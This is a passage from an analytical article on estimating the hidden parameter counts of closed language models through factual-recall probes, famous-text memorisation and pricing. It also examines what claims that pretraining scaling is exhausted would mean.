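| 4 | Qwen3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 26% | 96% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 3% | 95% |
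| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 1% | 67% |
| 7 | none | Where the river Bolshaya Khopa ends | 1% | 20% |

A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. In the revision of July 2026, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

N is the total parameter count in billions. To estimate an unknown size, one solves the equation for N:

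N = 10^((score − 0.242) / 0.159)

Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.392, which gives 8.8 billion parameters. It actually has 8.03 billion. GPT-5.5 scores 0.826, which gives about 4.7 trillion.

To test the line, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, with 72% of predictions within a factor of 2 and 86% within a factor of 3. The 90% prediction interval is a factor of 3.2 either way, so for GPT-5.5 it runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

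The estimate is sensitive to a few answers. Fourteen more correct answers in one tier raise the overall score by one point and the estimated size by about 16%. GPT-5.5 gets almost full marks in the first five tiers, so it differs from other leading models mostly in the last two, where about 40% of the questions are about computer scientists. The estimate also relies on extending the line to about three times the size of the largest open model used to fit it.

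For these reasons the revision calls its results "effective knowledge capacity", meaning the size of open model that would answer as many obscure questions as the tested model. This capacity is measured in parameters, but the closed model's actual parameter count may be quite different.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.5

In the first version of his paper, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread quickly on Twitter. Two independent reviewers, who write as Sturb and LawrenceC, repeated the analysis with his published code and got a very different result. Li revised the paper in response and thanked both reviewers in the new version.

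| Analysis | Points for a wrong answer | Questions | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's first version, April 2026 | −1, but no tier below 0 | 1,400 | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| The reviewers' correction, between April and July 2026 | −1 | 1,269 | 1.5 trillion | 256 billion to 8.3 trillion |
| Li's revision, July 2026 | 0 | 1,311 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

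Most of the drop from 9.7 to 1.5 trillion comes from a scoring rule. In the first version, a correct answer earned a point, a wrong answer lost a point and a refusal scored zero. Suppose a small model gets 10 questions in a tier right and 110 wrong, and refuses the other 80. Its score for the tier is (10 − 110)/200, or −0.5. According to the paper, such negative scores would be kept, but the code replaced them with zero. In this example, that raises the model's overall score by 7 points.

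This floor mainly helped small models, because they make many wrong guesses on hard questions. That flattened the fitted line, so the same lead in score corresponded to a bigger lead in size. The revision reports that, with this kind of scoring, ten times the parameters add 16.5 points with the floor and 29.5 points without it. A closed model that scored 10 points above an open one would seem 4 times as large with the floor and 2.2 times as large without it.

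The reviewers also removed 131 doubtful questions. Some asked about researchers who share a name with someone else in the field, and others had more than one defensible answer.

The reviewers' version isn't clearly a better way to estimate size. Without the floor, the line fits the open models worse (R² falls from 0.917 to 0.815) and the prediction interval is nearly twice as wide in each direction. The reviewers warned against treating 1.5 trillion as a confident estimate. They did show that a scoring choice the paper misdescribed could change the estimate several-fold.

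Li accepted this and said he had produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days, without outside review. He also published estimates of GPT-5.5's size for other combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. He said he should have reported a range, and that the method could not currently give reliable sizes for closed models.

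The revision removes the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier can score below zero and the floor makes no difference. This is a sensible way to settle the argument about the floor, but the estimate is still unstable. The same no-penalty scoring gave 7.6 trillion with the first version's data and 4.7 trillion in the revision. According to the revised paper, removing ambiguous questions changes the estimates for leading models by less than 5%, so most of this drop must come from other changes between the versions.

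The prediction intervals account only for how far open models scatter around a given fitted line, not for the choice of scoring rule or questions. That is why the first estimate, 9.7 trillion parameters, lies outside the reviewers' interval. The latest range, 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, therefore shows only the minimum uncertainty.

### When a model refuses to answer

The revised scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that refuses to answer when uncertain can therefore look smaller than one that guesses, since some guesses are right.

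Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% without reasoning, and Opus 4.8, a later version, scored 61.9%. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 points, so a drop of 11.6 points reduces the estimated size by a factor of 10^(11.6/15.9), or about 5.4. The estimate for Opus 4.8 is therefore 236 billion parameters, with a range of 74 to 753 billion.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* attributes the fall to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model. This effect can be large. Among older Claude models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, which on the line corresponds to a 22-fold difference in estimated size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the tier 5 questions, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%.

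Switching on reasoning can also change the estimate. Opus 4.1 scored 56.1% without reasoning and 70.7% with it, an eightfold difference in estimated size. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the estimate was 181 billion without reasoning and 2.2 trillion with it. These are extreme cases, and across 30 models tested both ways, reasoning added 2.3 points on average, enough to raise the estimate by about 40%.

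Still, refusals may not explain the whole fall from Opus 4.6 to 4.8. Li also compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to rare questions. Models built on the same parameters often give the same wrong answer, while unrelated models almost never do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same answer to 56% of the questions that both got wrong. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gave the same answer to none of the 15 questions that both got wrong. The sample is small, but the lack of matches suggests that Anthropic trained a new base model between the two versions, which could be a different size.

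Penalising wrong answers, as the first version did, raises the size estimates for models that often refuse to answer. As the penalty rises from 0 to 2 points, the central estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, falls by about 40%. But a penalty doesn't show whether a model knows the answer it refused to give, since a refusal earns the same score either way. It mostly changes the scores of the other models on the line. Telling every model to guess would be more direct, provided they all complied. Li lists finding prompts that bring out refused answers as an open problem.

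The calibration makes refusals a bigger problem because, before fitting the line, Li removed open models that refused excessively or that post-training had damaged. This is reasonable for finding how recall varies with size, but it means the 3.2-fold interval describes only models without those problems. An outsider testing a closed model can't know whether Li would have excluded it if its size were public. The full results include large errors, such as an estimate of 22 billion parameters for Hermes 3 405B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

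Li describes the estimates for models that refuse a lot as lower bounds, but they could still be too high because refusals aren't the only source of error. The line also overestimates some models. It puts DeepSeek V4 Flash at 1.5 trillion parameters, but the model has 284 billion.

### What survived the criticism

Two of Li's findings held up when the reviewers repeated his analysis, and both are more useful than the estimate for any single closed model.

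Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the revised calibration, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in score and active parameters explain 41%. This makes sense if facts are spread over all the experts, including those a model rarely uses. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, and the estimate from Li's line is 356 billion.

The gap between 67% and 41% exaggerates the advantage of total over active parameters, as the reviewers pointed out. These models have similar active counts, so any fit to those counts explains less of the variation. The advantage was much smaller in the first version's median error, which was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones. Even a modest advantage is useful, because generation speed and network width mostly indicate active parameters rather than total ones.

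The other finding is that open models of a given size haven't become noticeably better at recalling obscure facts. This conflicts with a simple reading of the Densing Law, by which the ability of the best models per parameter doubles every 3.5 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, by adding the release date to the line:

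score = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

In this fit, a model with twice the parameters scores about 4.5 points higher. If recall followed the Densing Law, models of a fixed size would gain those 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or about 1.3 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

The interval includes zero, but also some progress. A gain of 0.33 points a month would be equivalent to making a model 1.8 times as large every year, still far below the elevenfold gain that the Densing Law implies. The reviewers repeated the test on the first version's data with controls for the developer and model family, without the landmark models, and with and without the floor, and the predicted gain was too high every time.

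Rising refusal rates could have hidden some improvement, since a newer model that knows more but answers fewer questions can end up with the same score. But results from other tests make it unlikely that refusals explain the whole gap. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, another test of factual recall, rose by 0.03 points a month, although only ten models had been scored on it. So newer models got much better at reasoning for their size, but apparently not at storing facts.

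This gives factual recall an advantage over general benchmarks for estimating size, because better training is less likely to be mistaken for extra parameters. This doesn't refute the Densing Law, because Xiao and colleagues derived it from a different kind of benchmark.

### Predicting the next word of famous texts

Testing a model on obscure facts requires someone to choose the facts, check the answers and judge the replies. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) avoids much of this work by testing how well a model remembers 37 texts that nearly every developer trains on, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the United States Constitution. The model is given a few words from a random point in a text and has to predict the next one.

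The test uses excerpts of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, taken from 100 random positions per length in each text. Each excerpt appears in five differently worded prompts, and the position counts as correct if any of the five replies is right. The test also measures accuracy on four recent and obscure texts, to allow for general skill at predicting words, and records how much better the model does on the famous ones. This produces 444 numbers per model. The 123,000 prompts take a few million input tokens, whereas NightVision needed more than 200 billion to estimate the width of a large model.

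Nikolić turns these numbers into a size in two ways. One is to combine all 444 into a weighted average, z, with weights chosen so that z varies as much as possible from model to model. If size is the main reason why the models differ, z mostly reflects size. A fit to 19 dense open models gives

N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

where N is again in billions. The models have 8 to 405 billion parameters, and the fit has an R² of 0.95. With each model left out in turn, all 19 predictions were within a factor of two of the true size. To get a conservative lower bound for a new model, Nikolić halves the estimate.

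The second way compares two models directly. It averages the difference in their accuracy on each text over the six lengths, then adds up the 37 averages. To see how large a total could arise by chance, it flips the signs of the averages at random many times. If the real total is larger than about 95% of the random ones, the more accurate model is judged to be larger. Among all ordered pairs of the 19 dense models, about 91% of these judgments were correct.

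Nikolić compares a mixture-of-experts model with every dense model and takes the size of the largest dense model it beats, reasoning that a mixture-of-experts model shouldn't remember more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. The final lower bound is this size or half the estimate from the curve, whichever is higher. But the highest result is also the most likely to be too high, so the bounds need testing on models of known size.

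Nikolić did this for 16 open mixture-of-experts models and reports that none of the bounds exceeded the true size. The bounds ranged from 11% of the true size, for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, to 86%, for WizardLM-2 8x22B. The median is about 31%, which would make a typical model about three times as large as its bound, but the spread is too wide for this ratio to give a reliable size estimate.

The 86% figure is probably a mistake. Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22 billion. But its developers built it on Mixtral 8x22B, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* lists at 141 billion. The total is less than 176 billion because the experts share part of the network. If 141 billion is correct, the lower bound of 151 billion is slightly too high. The other 15 of the 16 bounds are then valid, and the closest of those reaches 60% of the true size.

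The direct comparison can't produce a bound above 405 billion parameters, because no dense model in the set is larger. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all have a bound of 405 billion, and so does Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. The next-largest dense model has 124 billion, so no bound can fall between those two sizes. The curve can give estimates above 405 billion, but only by extrapolating.

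The validation is also weaker for the largest models than it looks. The only two dense models with more than 124 billion parameters are Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, both versions of Llama 3.1 405B. When one was left out, the curve was still fitted to the other, so the test did not measure how well the method sizes an unrelated model that large.

For closed models, the bounds at least put smaller versions below larger ones. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano have lower bounds of 111, 12 and 2 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 has the same bound as some of its predecessors, and Nikolić takes this as evidence that OpenAI has stopped enlarging its models, but models with the same bound can differ greatly in size. Four open models also have a bound of 111 billion, and their true sizes range from 397 billion to 1 trillion. OpenAI could therefore have more than doubled the size of its models without changing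 the bound.

Refusals do seem to affect next-word prediction less. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, the score on Li's questions fell by 7.2 points, which corresponds to a nearly threefold drop in estimated size on his line. Nikolić's lower bound rose from 35 to 49 billion parameters. Neither result shows which model is larger, but the disagreement is consistent with Haiku 4.5 being more reluctant to answer questions about obscure facts.

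Nikolić's method also assumes that the famous texts appear about equally often in every developer's training data. As evidence, the paper reports that 56 models largely agree on which texts are easiest, with an average rank correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.428 on the four obscure texts. But models might also agree because some texts are more predictable, with more set phrases and repetition. The obscure texts were meant to rule this out, but rankings of only four texts are too noisy to do that convincingly.

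### Distillation, synthetic text and forgetting

Both methods assume that models of the same size had similar exposure to the facts or texts during training, and that the training favored retaining them to a similar degree. Developers can break this assumption even when they aren't trying to hide a model's size.

Distillation could make these estimates too high or too low. A small model trained on another model's outputs might store more obscure facts than it would after ordinary training, or fewer, depending on which topics those outputs cover. But it can't store more than its parameters have room for, however good its teacher is, so there should be a limit to how large distillation can make it appear.

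The few distilled models in Li's results don't settle this. DeepSeek used the output of its reasoning model R1 to train versions of two existing open models. Li's estimates are 119 billion parameters for the one with 70 billion and 16 billion for the one with 32 billion. The larger one was built on Llama 3.3 70B, which already had an estimate of 113 billion, so distillation hardly changed the result. Both models were distilled after pretraining, when they had already learned most of their facts. The estimates could be affected differently for closed models that learn from a larger model throughout pretraining.

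Synthetic text, which models write for training other models, poses a similar problem. If a developer replaces much of its web text with generated exercises in mathematics and programming, the training data will contain fewer founding years and fewer mentions of minor computer scientists. A large, skilful model could then score like a smaller one. Microsoft trained phi-4 heavily on synthetic text, but Li's line still estimates its size at 16 billion parameters, close to the actual figure of about 15 billion. The test of release dates also found no general decline in recall at a given size, though it covered only open models. A closed developer may have used much more synthetic text, and the quiz score alone would not show this.

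Post-training can also make a model forget texts, so Nikolić restricts the method to general-purpose models. A model specialised in programming, for instance, may have forgotten much of the literature it learned. Developers may also suppress long quotations to avoid copyright disputes, and this could affect quotations from public-domain books too. Nikolić does not claim that the method works in that case.

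A different kind of suppression could affect scores on Li's questions. Of the 600 questions in the three hardest tiers, 259 ask about individual computer scientists, many of them barely known to the public. Training a model to be careful about private individuals could lower its score on these questions, even if it has stored the answers. A fairer test would report the score for people separately from the score for rivers, bridges and museums, to show any large gap between them.

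Web search has the opposite effect, since a model that can look up a museum's founding year doesn't need to have stored it. Li argues that providers weren't running hidden searches, because no model got more than about 28% of the tier 7 questions right. Hidden reasoning could similarly inflate next-word accuracy, so Nikolić tested only models that allowed it to be switched off, which excluded OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro models.

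## Comparing the estimates for the same models

GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each have estimates from at least two of these methods. The estimates roughly agree for GPT-4o but differ by a factor of 18 for GPT-4.1.

### Three models side by side

All the figures below are total parameter counts. For the famous-text method, the value is the raw estimate from the fitted curve, and the last column gives the lower bound that Nikolić reports.

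| Model | Method | Date | Value | Range or bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Price and speed | December 2024 | 200 billion | 100 to 400 billion |
| GPT-4o | Famous texts | 2026 | 139 billion | at least 111 billion |
| GPT-4o | Knowledge Probes, first version | April 2026 | 720 billion | 240 billion to 2.2 trillion |
| GPT-4o | Knowledge Probes, revised line | July 2026 | 390 billion | 120 billion to 1.2 trillion |
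| Claude Opus 4.6 | Famous texts | 2026 | 866 billion | at least 433 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Knowledge Probes, first version | April 2026 | 5.3 trillion | 1.8 to 16 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Knowledge Probes, reviewers' correction | between April and July 2026 | 1.4 trillion | 245 billion to 8 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Knowledge Probes, revision | July 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion |
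| Claude Opus 4.6 | Regression on price | June 2026 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | Famous texts | 2026 | 122 billion | at least 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | Knowledge Probes, revision | July 2026 | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion |

The revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports a score of 65.4% for GPT-4o but doesn't estimate its size. Putting that score into the revised line gives (0.654 − 0.242)/0.159 = 2.59, and 10^2.59 is about 390 billion parameters.

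Some methods have few or no rows in the table. Erdil's article on price and speed came out before GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.6, and Ellis and colleagues give no figure for any closed model. The table also omits the MEDEC paper's figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o because it may repeat Erdil's.

Every range for GPT-4o includes 240 to 400 billion parameters. The estimates agree fairly well, given that Erdil used price and speed while the other methods test the model's recall.

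The three probe ranges for Opus 4.6 also overlap, but this is much weaker evidence because they come from largely the same questions, scored in different ways. If the model has an unusual tendency to refuse or guess, that could affect all three. The price regression's estimate is far above the rest and relies on a long extrapolation.

### The conflict over GPT-4.1

The published results for GPT-4.1 don't strictly contradict each other, because one is a lower bound of 111 billion parameters and the other is an estimate of 2.2 trillion. However, the raw text estimate of 122 billion does conflict with the 2.2 trillion estimate.

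The two estimates for GPT-4.1 are compatible with a true size of 410 to 620 billion parameters, but only if both methods missed by nearly their worst known errors, in opposite directions. The text method's worst miss on a model of known size was about fivefold, when it estimated 198 billion for MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters. An equally large underestimate would put GPT-4.1 at about 620 billion, just below the bottom of the probes' range. The probes' worst overestimate was 5.4-fold, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and an error that large would reduce their estimate for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 trillion to about 410 billion.

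About a dozen open mixture-of-experts models appear in both papers, and the two estimates for each model differ by at most a factor of 3.4. The table shows four of these models and four from OpenAI.

| Model | Actual total | Famous texts, raw | Revised probes line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 37 billion | 35 billion |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B | 300 billion | 89 billion | 73 billion |
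| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 64 billion | 216 billion |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 444 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | undisclosed | 122 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 mini | undisclosed | 21 billion | 500 billion |
| GPT-5.4 mini | undisclosed | 21 billion | 340 billion |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 17 billion | 245 billion |

(The last three probe values come from putting the models' published scores into the revised line.)

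The eighteenfold gap for GPT-4.1 is so far outside this pattern that at least one method's assumptions have probably failed. This has also happened with Hermes 3 405B, a dense model of known size. The text method came within a factor of two of its actual size, while the probes gave 22 billion parameters, probably because of the model's post-training.

GPT-4.1 almost always guesses, so refusals can't be the problem, but lucky guesses may inflate its estimate. The estimate falls from 2.2 to 1.2 trillion parameters when the scoring subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The 90% interval for the penalised estimate is 450 billion to 3.2 trillion, a factor of about 2.7 either way, which includes the 620 billion from the text method's worst case. Penalised scoring also fits the open models slightly better than unpenalised scoring, so it is at least as reasonable for a model that guesses this much.

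The probe estimate would also be too high if OpenAI's training text covers obscure facts unusually well. The results for OpenAI's open models count against this explanation, because the probes give 106 billion parameters for gpt-oss-120b and 16 billion for gpt-oss-20b, both close to the true sizes. But OpenAI may have trained those models on different text.

The text estimate would be too low if post-training made GPT-4.1 forget famous texts or avoid quoting them. The method also tends to underestimate mixture-of-experts models. For 15 of the 16 such models that Nikolić tested, the raw estimate was below the listed size, typically a little under half of it.

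The methods' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more for several OpenAI models, but by less than a factor of three for GPT-4o and GPT-5.3. This suggests that the gap depends on something OpenAI changes between models, and post-training is a likely candidate. Differences in pretraining text could also explain the variation, since we don't know which of these models share a base model.

Researchers measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's width in early 2024. A dense model of that width would normally have 7 to 10 billion parameters, which is much closer to the text method's estimate of 17 billion than to the probes' 245 billion. But if GPT-3.5 Turbo is a mixture of experts, its total could be much larger than its width suggests, so the measurement doesn't settle which estimate is better.

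On balance, the text method's assumption is more likely to have failed for GPT-4.1. The method usually underestimates size, and suppressed quotation would make the underestimate worse. It's harder to explain how a small model could answer 82% of the tier 5 questions and 47% of those in tier 6. Still, DeepSeek V4 Flash answers 78% and 44% with only 284 billion parameters, so GPT-4.1 doesn't need trillions of parameters to score this high. The probes may well overestimate its size, but by less than the text method underestimates it.

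A test for suppressed quotation could show GPT-4.1 passages it fails to continue and ask which book and chapter they come from. If it identifies them much better than open models with similar next-word scores, it has probably memorized more of the texts than it reproduces.

### How to combine estimates

Errors in these methods are multiplicative, so it makes sense to average the logarithms of the estimates. The ordinary average of 200 billion and 2 trillion is 1.1 trillion, which is 5.5 times the first number but about half the second. Averaging the logarithms gives about 630 billion, a factor of 3.2 from each.

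1. Write down the model version, date and reasoning setting for each estimate, and whether it refers to total parameters, active parameters or effective knowledge capacity. Don't average different quantities as if they were the same.
2. Check how each method did on models of known size that resemble the target. Use those errors instead of the error on the models that fit the method best, and drop any estimate that relies on a long extrapolation.
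3. Keep lower bounds separate from estimates. A bound can raise the bottom of the final range, but it shouldn't go into the average, because it would pull the result down even when the bound is correct.
4. Group methods that can fail for the same reason, and count each group once. Different scorings of the same answers belong in one group.
5. Average the logarithms across groups and convert back. If two groups are much further apart than their known errors allow, don't average them. Work out which assumption probably failed, and report a range that reflects the doubt.
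6. Report the range first, with its methods and dates. A central value is optional.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong with the probes and the famous texts. They use different questions, but both measure what a model has memorised and will produce. For Llama 4 Scout they give 35 and 37 billion parameters, both about a third of the true size, so treating their agreement as independent confirmation would lead to false confidence. Both are also too low by a factor of about three or four for ERNIE 4.5 300B. A price-and-speed estimate has its own errors, such as a wrong guess at the profit margin, but a model's refusal to quote a book doesn't affect it.

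For GPT-4o, the price and speed methods give 200 billion parameters, and the memory methods, represented by the revised probes, give 390 billion. The geometric mean is about 280 billion. We keep a threefold error on this mean because Erdil's factor of two was a rough judgement and the estimates may refer to different versions of GPT-4o. If each estimate had an independent threefold error, the error of the mean would be only about 2.2-fold. The threefold error gives a range of 93 to 840 billion, and the text method's bound raises the bottom to 111 billion. A fair summary is 110 to 840 billion parameters, based on estimates from December 2024 to July 2026.

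Opus 4.6 has only one usable group because the price regression is excluded. The revised probes give 1.3 trillion parameters without reasoning and 1.6 trillion with it, and applying the 3.2-fold interval to both gives a range of about 390 billion to 5.1 trillion. The text bound raises the lower end to 433 billion, so the final range as of July 2026 is about 430 billion to 5 trillion, hardly narrower than the probes' own interval.

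Averaging the two estimates for GPT-4.1 doesn't make sense. Their geometric mean is about 520 billion parameters, which is more than four times the text estimate (122 billion) and less than a quarter of the probe estimate (2.2 trillion). If the text method failed, the probes' two scorings together suggest 450 billion to 6.9 trillion. Lowering the bottom slightly, to allow for an overestimate like the one for DeepSeek V4 Flash, gives a range of about 400 billion to 7 trillion as of July 2026. The lower half of that range is more plausible, because GPT-4.1 guesses so often and the text estimate is so low. If the probes failed much more badly than they have on any model of known size, even 400 billion would be too high.

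### What a threefold range can answer

A range of a factor of three either way is precise enough for questions about order of magnitude. GPT-4o's range is above the size of any model that runs on an ordinary laptop and below the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. At one byte per parameter, even a model at the top of the range would fit in the memory of eight H200 chips.

These estimates can't show whether a new model is 50% larger than its predecessor, or even twice as large. If the estimates for two models have independent threefold errors, the error in the ratio of their sizes is about 4.7-fold, so a smaller difference could easily be due to estimation error. Using the same method for both models helps if its errors cancel, as they may when the developer gave both similar post-training, but we can't assume they will. The text method estimates that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are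 about the same size, while the revised probes estimate that GPT-4.1 is more than five times as large.

A threefold range for total parameters also isn't enough to estimate what a model costs to run or how much compute its training took, because both depend on the number of active parameters. Two models with the same total could differ more than tenfold in training compute.

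## What it would mean for pretraining scaling to be exhausted

People use "scaling is over" for at least five different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. Even someone who knew the exact training compute of every closed model would have to decide which claim to test.

### Five claims and their tests

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
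| Loss: it stops falling as the formula predicts | Several well-run large models miss a loss forecast made in advance | Large models keep hitting their forecasts |
| Ability: loss falls, but useful abilities don't improve | Base models with lower loss do no better on hard tasks after the same post-training | They do better |
| Cost: abilities improve, but not enough to repay the expense | Developers lose money on larger models, even counting their use as teachers for smaller ones | Larger models earn back what they cost to train and run |
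| Text: suitable text runs out | Extra compute lowers loss only when the developer adds fresh text | Repeated or synthetic text keeps loss on the predicted line |
| Spending: developers put their money elsewhere because it pays better | Pretraining's share of compute shrinks although loss still follows the forecast | Pretraining budgets grow as fast as the rest |

Only the loss claim contradicts the scaling law. A developer could meet every loss forecast and still stop enlarging its models because customers won't pay for the improvement, or because the same chips improve the models more when used for reinforcement learning. Running out of text wouldn't refute the law either, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models trained mostly on unrepeated text.

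A disappointing release is compatible with all five claims, and with none of them.

### What ten times the compute buys

The loss formula has a size penalty, A/N^α, and a data penalty, B/D^β. When a developer splits its compute C in the best way, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these into the formula shows that both penalties shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

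Besiroglu and colleagues put α at 0.3478 and β at 0.3658, so the reducible loss scales with compute to the power −0.178. Ten times the compute multiplies that loss by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66, which removes about a third of it. α and β each have a standard error of 0.02, and moving both up or down by that much puts the share removed between 32% and 35%.

Chinchilla's split was close to the best one, so its reducible loss of 0.157 is a convenient starting point.

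| Training compute, in FLOP | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.030 | 1.848 | 0.015 |

Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by two thirds as much, so the gain per operation falls about fifteenfold. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. Returns have diminished like this for as long as the law has held, including in years when the results impressed people, so the pattern is not a sign of trouble.

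A new model can also improve less than its predecessor did because its developer increased compute by less. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, successive GPT generations had each used roughly a hundred times more compute than the last. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4. By the formula, a tenfold increase that follows a hundredfold one lowers loss by about a quarter as much. If ability instead rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, as Ho and colleagues assumed, the tenfold increase brings half the improvement. Either way, GPT-4.5 was going to disappoint people who expected another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

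### What a break in the law would look like

Diminishing returns mean that successive gains get smaller, whereas a break in the scaling trend would mean that a developer's gain fell short of its forecast.

Suppose a developer has followed the table up to 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and forecasts a loss of 1.886 for a run ten times as large. If the model reaches 1.887, the law has held, even if users don't notice the small improvement. If it reaches only 1.905, the loss has fallen by less than half the forecast amount.

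One such miss would be weak evidence of a break. The run may have had a fault, the learning rate may have been wrong for a model that size, or the training text may have been worse or partly repeated. The forecast could also be poor, since this formula gets less accurate the further one extrapolates it. If several developers had misses that grew with compute, and no one could find an ordinary cause, the misses would be hard to explain without a break.

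Overtraining can produce the same loss. The best split of 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a model with about 740 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens. If the developer wants a model that is cheaper to run and trains 100 billion parameters on 98 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.905. An outsider who knew only the compute and the loss would mistake the choice of a smaller model for a failed forecast.

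Total loss also flattens as it approaches the floor, even if the reducible part keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold step. To tell this flattening from a break in the trend, a developer needs a good estimate of the floor, E, which is hard to get from models still far above it. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, as large as the entire reducible loss in the last row of the table.

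OpenAI ran a suitable test in 2023. It used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, and reported that the forecast was accurate.

### What the sceptics claim

Doubts about pretraining scaling first became widespread in November 2024. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, written a month later, quotes the main reports. The Information wrote that Orion, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, improved on earlier models, but that the increase in quality was "far smaller" than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Bloomberg wrote that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late.

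These reports support at most the cost claim. They don't show that abilities had stopped rising, since Orion did improve. They also don't show that loss missed its forecast, because a model can fall short of expectations even when its loss is as predicted. SemiAnalysis disputed the account of Claude 3.5 Opus, saying that the model had scaled "appropriately" and that Anthropic used it internally to generate training text and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. If so, the larger model may have been worth training even without a release.

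Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, has made two of the claims. He made the text claim in a December 2024 talk, where he said that pretraining as people knew it would end because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to learn from. In November 2025 he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*), which is closest to the spending claim. He didn't say that loss had stopped falling. His company also depends on investors believing that new ideas matter more than the largest data centre.

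Gary Marcus's main claim, which is separate from the five, is that scaling alone won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, says much the same about human-level AI. Both could be right even if loss followed the formula perfectly, text were unlimited and every model made a profit.

Marcus also makes the cost claim. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, published in March 2026, he called the latest efforts of Meta and xAI two failed and colossally expensive experiments. His evidence was that Meta's new model was good but not great, and that Musk had said xAI "was not built right first time around". But an experiment on scaling would need to hold the rest of the recipe fixed, and a badly run company can waste compute whether or not scaling works. In *Sam Altman concedes that we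 need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, written about the same time, Marcus took Altman's hope for a new architecture as a sign that insiders were losing faith. However, wanting a better architecture doesn't imply that the current one has stopped improving.

"On the Slow Death of Scaling", an essay by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, argues that better training lets small models catch up with large ones, according to News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026). That article is a weak source because an AI model wrote it. Its example is Llama 3 8B, which outscored Falcon 180B a year after Falcon's release with about 1/22 of the parameters. This is good evidence against judging a model by its size, but weaker evidence about scaling, because Meta could apply the better training to larger models too.

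Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, has stressed that scaling laws predict little improvement for each multiple of compute. This is an argument for the cost claim, not for a break. His latest contribution, from November 2026, concerns the evidence on loss and is discussed below.

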